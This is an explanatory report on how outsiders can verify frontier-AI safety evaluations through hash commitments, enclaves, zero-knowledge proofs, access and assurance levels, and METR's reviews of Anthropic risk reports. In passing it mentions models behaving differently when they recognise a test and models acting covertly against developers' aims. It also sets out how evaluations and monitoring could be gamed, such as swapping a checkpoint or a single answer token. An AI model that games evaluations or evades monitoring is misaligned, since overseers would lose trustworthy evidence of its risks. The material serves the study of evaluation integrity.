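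If evaluators hide a test from the developer, the developer can't help improve it. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even though evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew.

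A neutral intermediary could hold both sides' secrets, but both would have to trust it. Three technical methods reduce the need for that trust: a published hash, which is a fingerprint of the files; an enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer; and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it.

| Can the method show that... | Published hash | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
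|---|---|---|---|
| the items are the ones chosen beforehand? | Yes, once their owner reveals them to a reviewer | Yes, if it checks them against a published hash | Yes, if the proof includes their hash |
| the tested model is the one customers get? | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, if the developer also proves its replies to customers |
| the score is correct? | Only if a reviewer reruns the test | Yes, if the grading happens inside | Yes, if the proof covers the grading |
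| the test is valid? | No | No | No |
| **Can the items stay hidden from the developer?** | Only until the developer runs them | Yes | No |

### Publishing a fingerprint before the test

A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. An evaluator and a developer could use it as follows:

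1. The evaluator collects the items, answer key and grading script. The developer sets aside the checkpoint it plans to test.
2. Each adds a long random number, called a salt, to its own files and hashes the result.
3. Both publish their hashes before the test, in a place that reliably records the date.
4. They run the test and publish the score.
5. Later, each "opens" its hash by giving the files and the salt to a reviewer, or to the public if the files are harmless. Anyone who has them can recompute the hash and compare.

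Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment, because its owner can no longer change the files without detection.

The salt prevents guessing. If the evaluator commits to the answer key of a ten-question test with four options per question, there are only 1,048,576 possible keys. Without a salt, anyone with a laptop could hash them all and find the match. With a secret 256-bit salt, they would also have to guess a number with 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A committed result also needs a salt, since "crossed the threshold" and "did not cross" would otherwise give only two hashes to try.

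If the evaluator commits to each item separately, with its own salt, it can reveal some items and keep the rest private. A reviewer could choose a few at random, and the evaluator could not swap in better ones after seeing the selection. A developer could also commit to the full list of tests it plans to run, so a reviewer could later check whether the model report left any out.

A commitment to the checkpoint can serve as a version number. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works, so that evaluators can tell whether two results concern the same version. A salted hash can be that identifier if the developer reuses the same hash every time it tests that checkpoint. A reviewer with access can confirm that the hash matches the file.

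The hash alone does not show that anyone ran the committed files, or that the published score came from them. A developer could also commit to ten checkpoints and later reveal only the one with the most favorable result, so outsiders need to know how many hashes it published. A hash dated in March shows that the test items existed by then, but someone may still have trained a model on them.

To check the score, a reviewer has to rerun the test on the opened checkpoint, so the developer must keep that checkpoint. Small rounding differences between machines can change a model's answers, but exact reruns can still be possible. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, obtained identical outputs with unmodified software by fixing the right conditions, and predicted the exact outputs of several generations of Nvidia chips. The developer therefore has to record its hardware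 and software in the detail that the RMM's environment axis requires.

### Running the test inside an enclave

An enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from that secret to sign a hash of the software it is running. A remote user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hash with that of the expected software, and only then sends data. Engineers call the signed report an attestation, but unlike a reviewer's attestation, it covers only what is running on the machine.

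Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can share an enclave without seeing each other's files:

1. The developer provides a mock interface, a stand-in that accepts the same kind of requests as the real model. The evaluator uses it to write and debug its test code.
2. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. Both check the signed report.
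3. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator sends in its prompts and test code. Each uses an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. Each side reviews the other's code with the trade secrets blacked out. A tool checks that the hidden passages call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it. It then shuts down.

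Trask and colleagues tried this with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the evaluation, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own private prompts. An earlier trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the privacy group OpenMined had used the old GPT-2 model and a biology dataset as public stand-ins. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), that evaluation ran in under two hours, but Anthropic could see the evaluation code. Trask and colleagues believe theirs was the first to protect both one organisation's proprietary weights and another's closed benchmark.

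Their diagram shows only aggregate results leaving the enclave. In the AVERI evaluation, the model's full answers also left, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. A developer might refuse such an evaluation of a helpful-only checkpoint, whose answers could contain hazardous instructions. It would have less reason to refuse a multiple-choice test such as the VCT, because a script inside the enclave could grade the answers and release only the score.

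Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article rather than their own measurements. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The team reports neither the scores nor the size of the model, which ran on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. The team lists enclaves that span many machines as future work.

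The trial's main weakness is how much it relied on Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them, and here the cloud company was also the developer under test. Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it could neither inspect all of it nor check it against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system from its public source to confirm its hash, because each build includes private signing keys. The trial shows that two organisations can agree on the procedure and make it work, but it is much weaker evidence that Google had no way to read the prompts. Using a competitor's cloud and fully inspected code would strengthen that evidence.

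Even then, the check would require some trust in the chip maker, because the lowest layers of its software are closed. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the stated protections of Nvidia's H100, the GPU used in the trial, do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Whoever rents the machine can also switch it off, so the evaluator should record every run that starts, as well as those that finish.

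An enclave links a score to whatever weights the developer sent in. To link it to a particular checkpoint, the developer would have to publish that checkpoint's hash beforehand, and the enclave would have to confirm that the submitted weights match it. Customers would still need separate evidence that the same checkpoint answers their requests.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the developer can't see the prompts or answers, only the evaluator can catch an error such as the misconfigured runs behind GPT-6 Astra's first health scores. A mock interface helps the evaluator find faulty code, but it can't show that a different way of prompting would have drawn much better performance from the real model.

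### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer runs the model and produces a file showing that weights with a certain hash gave a certain output for a certain input. A verifier can check the file without seeing the weights, and a developer that used other weights would have almost no chance of producing a file that passes.

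*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this to whole evaluations. Its software turns a model into a long list of arithmetic steps and generates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer runs the test normally, makes a proof for each answer, and bundles the proofs with the hash of the weights. To keep the answers secret, it can make a further proof that covers only the final score. Later, a customer who doubts that the same model is in use can challenge the developer to prove one of the model's replies, and compare the hash in that proof with the one in the bundle.

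In 2024 the method was far too slow for frontier models. The largest language model timed had 250,000 parameters, and a proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes). Each token, a word or part of a word, needed its own proof, so a 100-token answer would have taken more than three days unless several machines shared the work. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applied a similar method to an image-recognition model and left language models to later work.

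Proofs now cover models more than a million times larger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that researchers at Anthropic and several partner institutions released in November 2026. They tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system, which handles smaller models but longer texts.

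| System | Largest model | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for one run of the model | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token sequence | No |

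The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they show the trend better than they rank the systems. The FlashProve time is for a single request, as cited in *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method. FlashProve is more efficient when it handles many requests at once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, still at about 72 times the GPU cost of running the model normally. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

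These costs are manageable for a short evaluation. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving ten runs of a 300-question test would cost about $190 if every request were that long. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. The ten runs would require 3,000 proofs, or 15% of that number. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for open models and for auditors.

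FlashProve hides the weights but checks less. According to Solberg, each proof covers 1,024 tokens and by default checks only that the last one was the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, which developers commonly use to generate answers. FlashProve could suit a multiple-choice test in which the model answers immediately with a letter. But Anthropic runs the VCT with the model's thinking turned on, and a model can easily write more than 1,024 tokens before it answers.

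Both systems also prove results for an altered copy of the model, not the original. Companies run their models with rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly between machines. FlashProve and Sable use whole numbers instead, so that every step has one right answer. On ordinary text, FlashProve's copy chose a different next token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one sample and 9.4% in another. For Sable's main test model, the figure was 13.7%. The effect on test scores may be much smaller, since two other models that Solberg converted stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. An error of that size would not matter for Mythos 5.1's VCT score, which is far above its threshold, but it could change the result for a score closer to the threshold.

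In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that a proof about a copy doesn't show what the company runs. Song's alternative commits the provider to its real weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule, then checks a random sample of the calculations, allowing for rounding error. This would let outsiders confirm that a version name still refers to the same model, which the RMM's versioning axis takes on trust. But Song's full proofs so far are for very small models, such as one with 0.6 billion parameters.

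Random checks also miss small amounts of cheating. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip or replace just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song reasons that companies cheat to save money, and that swapping in a cheaper model changes nearly all of the work. But a developer might instead cheat to pass a safety test. In a multiple-choice test, it could run the right model in full and change only the final letter, which may be one token among thousands. Song explicitly excludes such tampering from the guarantee.

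Some methods need less computation than a full proof because they reveal part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that takes milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The proofs contain some of the model's weights, so a developer with a closed model would probably reject this method.

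None of these proofs hides the questions from the developer, which has to feed them to the model. South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks, but in their example the developer owns the test and hides it from everyone else. Bucknall and colleagues criticise South's proposal and other early ones for assuming that the developer can see the whole audit. An evaluator that relies on zero-knowledge proofs therefore has to treat its questions as used after one run. If it has a large reserve, as MLCommons does, it can commit to a fresh set for each model. Otherwise an enclave protects the questions better, but the evaluator has to trust the hardware.

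### A correct score on a bad test

Even a perfect proof that a test produced a given score doesn't show that the score is meaningful. If the test's answer key is wrong, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof will confirm a score based on the wrong answers. If the testers used a poor prompt, either method will confirm that the model did badly with that prompt. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) likewise says that the soundness of any safety claim depends on the test behind it.

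Mathematical proofs also cannot verify human graders' judgments. A proof could show that the model wrote the text Anthropic's chemistry experts read, and that their conflicting ratings were averaged correctly, but not which expert was right.

South and colleagues suggest publishing separate proofs of facts about a hidden dataset. A developer might prove that a test has 300 questions, or that none of them appears in a published list. An expert still has to read the questions and answers to judge whether the questions resemble the work of making a weapon and whether the answers are right.

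## What does confidential review by outsiders add?

In a confidential review, an outside expert judges a secret test, or a company's unpublished argument for releasing a model, under a confidentiality agreement. The expert then publicly reports the conclusion and as much of the evidence as the company allows.

In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales for describing such reviews. One scale grades how much access the outsider gets, and the other grades how much the outsider has to take on the company's word.

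### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three levels of access for outsiders who test a model for dangerous capabilities. The levels are called AL1, AL2 and AL3, and each includes everything in the levels below it. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and the levels are meant to fill that gap.

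| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Querying the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; reading its reasoning; switching safety filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; the probability of each output token; the filters' responses | Full view of the model's internal states; fine-tuning towards a custom goal; direct access to the filters |
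| Training data | Topics left out; hazardous topics left in; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the company selected them |
| Deployment settings | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Sampling settings; configuration of connected tools and data | Design of the scaffolding |
| The company's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
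| Safeguards | A list of them; the filters' design and error rates | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

Researchers call AL1 "black-box" access because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They call AL2 "grey-box" and AL3 "white-box" access.

The probabilities available at AL2 can reveal a rare dangerous answer that an evaluator with AL1 access would probably miss. Suppose a model answers a question immediately, and once in every 1,000 attempts it gives a dangerous one-word answer. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing that answer. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can see the answer's 0.1% probability after asking once. But evaluators can also use the probabilities to help work out the model's size and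 other details of its design, which is one reason companies hesitate to share them.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle any that remain. Companies have also provided several parts of it before, on separate occasions. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. AL3 is more experimental. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and no company appeared to have revealed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

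They match AL1 to what the EU code calls "best practice", but companies have often missed its time limit. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Extra information also helps them less if they have no time to use it. A longer review has a drawback too, because the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

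The definitions of AL1 and AL2 are not entirely consistent about time. Charnock and colleagues say that AL1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests and that AL2 evaluators have more, yet they set the same 20-day minimum for both. They also allow a company to offer different levels for different kinds of access, so a company could let evaluators fine-tune its model, as AL2 requires, but give them only a week. Separate grades for model access, information and time would show this, just as a maturity profile shows differences that a single RMM level hides.

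### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with generous access may still have to believe a good deal of what the company says. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits by how far they depend on such trust. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to reviews of a whole company as well as to tests of one model:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This is the best that current practice achieves, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
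- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted as they examine the company's systems, procedures and risks. This is not yet feasible.
- At AAL-4, auditors can rule out the possibility that the company deceived them about anything important. This is not feasible yet either.

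The wider scope matters because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it, for example if someone steals its weights. Besides testing models, auditors would therefore interview staff and examine training, computing resources and records of safety decisions.

A high level of model access does not guarantee a high level of assurance. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator full access to the inside of a checkpoint for 30 days, and the evaluator accepts the developer's word that customers will get the same checkpoint. The model access is AL3, but the evaluator would not detect that the developer had handed over the wrong checkpoint. Zero-knowledge proofs of the model's replies to customers could show whether the checkpoints match. They would not help with a claim such as "our staff reported no serious incidents", which an auditor can check only by talking to staff and reading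 records.

Brundage and colleagues would also have each finding lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. For example, an audit of a model with certain filters would expire if the company removed those filters. They suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as management, at regular intervals, together with new reviews after a release or a serious incident and automatic monitoring of the model itself.

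The paper's lead author works at AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini inside an enclave, and other co-authors work at organisations whose main work is evaluating models. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers would also gain if audits became standard.

### What METR found at Anthropic

One of those organisations is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Since October 2025 it has published several reviews of reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models.

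METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received drafts with and without redactions, so it knew what the public would not see. It still had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and acknowledged that a determined developer could have gamed the process. In Brundage's terms, the review is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

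In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text. Besides Anthropic's evidence, METR used its own estimate of how long a software task the model could handle and early results from several unreleased evaluations. METR had not produced the task estimate specifically for this review, but a reviewer with its own tests is harder to mislead than one that only reads documents.

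The report changed while METR was reviewing it. METR wrote one review of the version dated February 11 and another of a document it received on March 3, which it expected the public version to resemble. It promised a further review if the published text differed in important ways. If reviewers don't track versions this way, an attestation can end up applying to a text that nobody outside the company has read, just as a test score can come from a checkpoint that nobody outside can use.

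METR disagreed with Anthropic most directly in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. As in March, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review. The updated review covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

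A claim can be true even if the argument for it is poor, and this distinction is central to METR's later reviews. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues at length that harm from misalignment is unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from remaining misalignment. An appendix describes how the company monitors its staff's use of the models, with some automated checks that run afterwards and others that block actions before they happen.

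Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's response on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

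METR had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore, in METR's judgment, have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered this by reading more carefully. The public still can't see the examples, so it has to rely on METR's account of what they imply.

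A bare attestation that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have hidden most of this. The reasons for the agreement also determine how long it lasts. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if the risk is low only because the models are limited, each more capable model weakens the case that it is low.

On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

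A public statement can be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

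A zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed that 1.97 is less than two, but it took a person who had read both versions to notice that the comparison was misleading.

### What the companies let METR publish

METR's terms varied from project to project, and a project could involve more than one company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. To assess whether such agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company, METR examined what harmful actions they could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity.

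METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence on how the companies control their agents. It then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR put in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the rest of that report, including its conclusions.

| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Misalignment review, October 20 | Assessment of research speed, November 5 |
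|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests of internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report only | About eleven weeks of internal data and interviews at Anthropic |
| Company's rights | To approve the release of non-public evidence | To veto the whole review or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes them | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

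Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review but did not. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments and left their conclusions unchanged. This is reassuring about the review itself, but less reassuring about the arrangement, because when a company can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews it allowed and cannot tell whether it blocked any others, or how many.

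METR's November assessment had better terms than the October review, but its evidence section was less informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Brinsa writes that METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with the researchers who could explain them. This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. The October reviewers had seen only one document, much of which was already public. METR's deeper access probably improved its judgment while leaving readers less able to check it.

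Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason, and arguably also a safety reason for anyone who wants the industry to slow down. The Frontier Model Forum's strictest tiers are based on a different concern, the fear of helping criminals. Anthropic's reason would probably apply to almost any detailed evidence about how fast a company is progressing.

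METR's main protection is its right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. In November, METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR's reviews include a statement about redactions even when there are none, so readers don't have to guess whether anything was redacted.

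Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, which is a lot to ask here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it. If the only secret were a multiple-choice score, an honest reviewer who had seen the score would be enough. When experts could reasonably read the same evidence differently, the reviewer also needs good judgment, and readers can't assess that judgment without seeing some of the evidence.

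Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR, draws the same distinction in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra writes that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then learn from each other's safety work, researchers outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

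Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right model for now. An auditor compares a company's claims with the facts, but claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and looking for evidence. If this is right, a high assurance level would mean little in this area until companies made more precise claims. Auditing suits dangerous-capability evaluations better, since an auditor can at least compare a reported virology score with the logs.

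Even METR does not fully meet Cotra's standard. It published an appendix on methods with its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret those findings about as well as the investigators could, but a reader of November's assessment of Anthropic could not do the same.

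### Independence, time and staff

Anthropic has since loosened some of its control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Akinai (2026), for the Japanese news site *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that the six team members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, and the consulting firm Accenture.

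The October review of the misalignment section fell outside this arrangement because METR had already agreed to do it on the older terms.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

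METR's reviews are some evidence against the worst version of this charge. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to tell the public that a company's report failed to support its conclusion, or that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked. The point about authority still stands, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't delay a release, and Anthropic decides whether METR's access continues.

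Money creates a similar dependence. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, but an evaluator that loses access can't do the work. The embedded team also uses hardware and office space that Anthropic supplies, which may be the safest way to handle secrets but makes the team more dependent on Anthropic day to day.

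Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people moving between audit and industry jobs be required to wait before starting. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit body, with standards approved by government, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company they audit. Most of these remedies require action by someone other than the companies and the auditors, though none requires new technology.

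Longer access doesn't necessarily make reviews timely. METR worked on the November assessment from August 12 to October 29, far longer than the 20 business days in the EU code. But its accompanying review covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, and its verdict became public 16 weeks after that date. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Reviews on this schedule can improve the next risk report, but they can't affect the decision to release the models they cover. An embedded team could raise concerns while staff are still deciding, if the company shows it the evidence in time.

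A standard contract could save both sides some of the time they now spend negotiating. The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. The standard also recommends that they receive, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, information about its training, earlier internal test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. The word "enough" leaves room for argument, as "appropriate" does in the EU code. A contract that specified a level for each kind of access would leave less room.

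The shortage of qualified reviewers is harder to fix, because few people understand both frontier models and a field such as virology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations team up or subcontract, and that a new accreditation programme certify specialists. Each additional organisation with access is also another target for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

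Reviewers who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Companies can limit both risks by letting reviewers read the most sensitive material only on site, giving them accounts that expire, and splitting secrets among members of a team. Splitting secrets can weaken the review, however, because it may leave no single reviewer with enough information to notice that two pieces of evidence conflict.

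## How strong a claim can private evidence support?

An attestation shows that an outsider has examined the withheld evidence. It doesn't settle how strong a public claim the developer may then make, or whether the developer may make any claim based on evidence that no outsider has seen. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, allow a paper only weaker claims when fewer people can check its evidence.

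### What authors would declare

The rule would cover papers that make a "frontier AI safety claim" about a highly capable general-purpose model, if the claim could influence regulation, standards or purchasing. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A smaller model also qualifies if the paper reports any test of whether it helps with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result. The claim must be a judgment, such as "safe enough to release". A score reported without such a judgment doesn't count.

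Authors would list every such claim in a claim inventory. For each one, they would name the artefacts needed to check it, request a disclosure tier and describe any uncertainty that limited access creates. They would also write a scope statement covering four things:

- which version of the system they tested, such as a training checkpoint or the product that customers use
- whether they tested it offline or in live use
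- which parts of the pipeline were present, such as elicitation, monitoring and human escalation
- what remains uncertain, such as the automatic grader's error rate or whether the model noticed that it was being tested

If the scope statement is missing or vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited in scope, even if all the evidence is public.

| Disclosure tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the evidence can support |
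|---|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or a stand-in, model version and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary empirical claim |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors; a public summary and reasons for the redactions | A strong but qualified claim |
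| Restricted | Not even confidential review is possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context or description, but no claim about a threshold or a release |

Reviewers could challenge the tier that authors request. If the authors refused a change, the paper would carry the label "Restricted Claim" instead of "Publicly Reproducible" or "Confidentially Reviewed". In the first year, NeurIPS would only add the inventory to its author checklist, which requires no secure facilities. The confidential panel would follow in the second year, and the labels and penalties in the third.

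### Three claims about one model

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper makes a claim in each tier.

The main claim is that the model stays below a threshold for "medium uplift", meaning moderate help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence is a private set of 2,400 prompts, so the claim belongs in the controlled tier. The panel receives the prompts, the grading rules, the scores and the reasons for the threshold, along with access to the checkpoint.

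A second claim is that training raised the refusal rate on a public set of harmful prompts from 71% to 94%. (The example has "reduces", an evident slip.) Anyone can check this claim, so it gets ordinary empirical support. The third is that 90 days of monitoring after deployment suggested no escalation of incidents. This evidence is restricted, so the paper can mention it as context but can't use it to justify a release. The example gives no reason why a panel could not have seen the monitoring records.

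The panel finds the main claim "adequately supported within the stated scope" and adds three caveats. On a sample of 200 prompts, the automatic grader disagreed with most human graders about 8% of the time, and the authors did not carry this error through to the threshold. They prompted the model without scaffolding, so the result does not cover its use as an agent. They also did not test whether the model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. (The scope statement gives the grader's error rate as "not estimated", although the panel quotes one.)

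The grading error alone could reverse the conclusion, although the public summary calls these gaps "minor". Suppose the threshold is dangerous help on 5% of the prompts, and the grader finds it on 72 of the 2,400, or 3%. An 8% error rate means about 192 wrong grades. If all of them were dangerous answers that the grader missed, the true total would be 264, or 11%.

The panel also misses a mismatch between the paper's title and its main test. The title credits "Constitutional Refusal Training" with bringing the model below the threshold, but the main test was run with the model's refusals relaxed and its safeguards turned off. Though this is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, a low score under those conditions provides little evidence about whether refusal training worked.

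### Evidence that only the developer has seen

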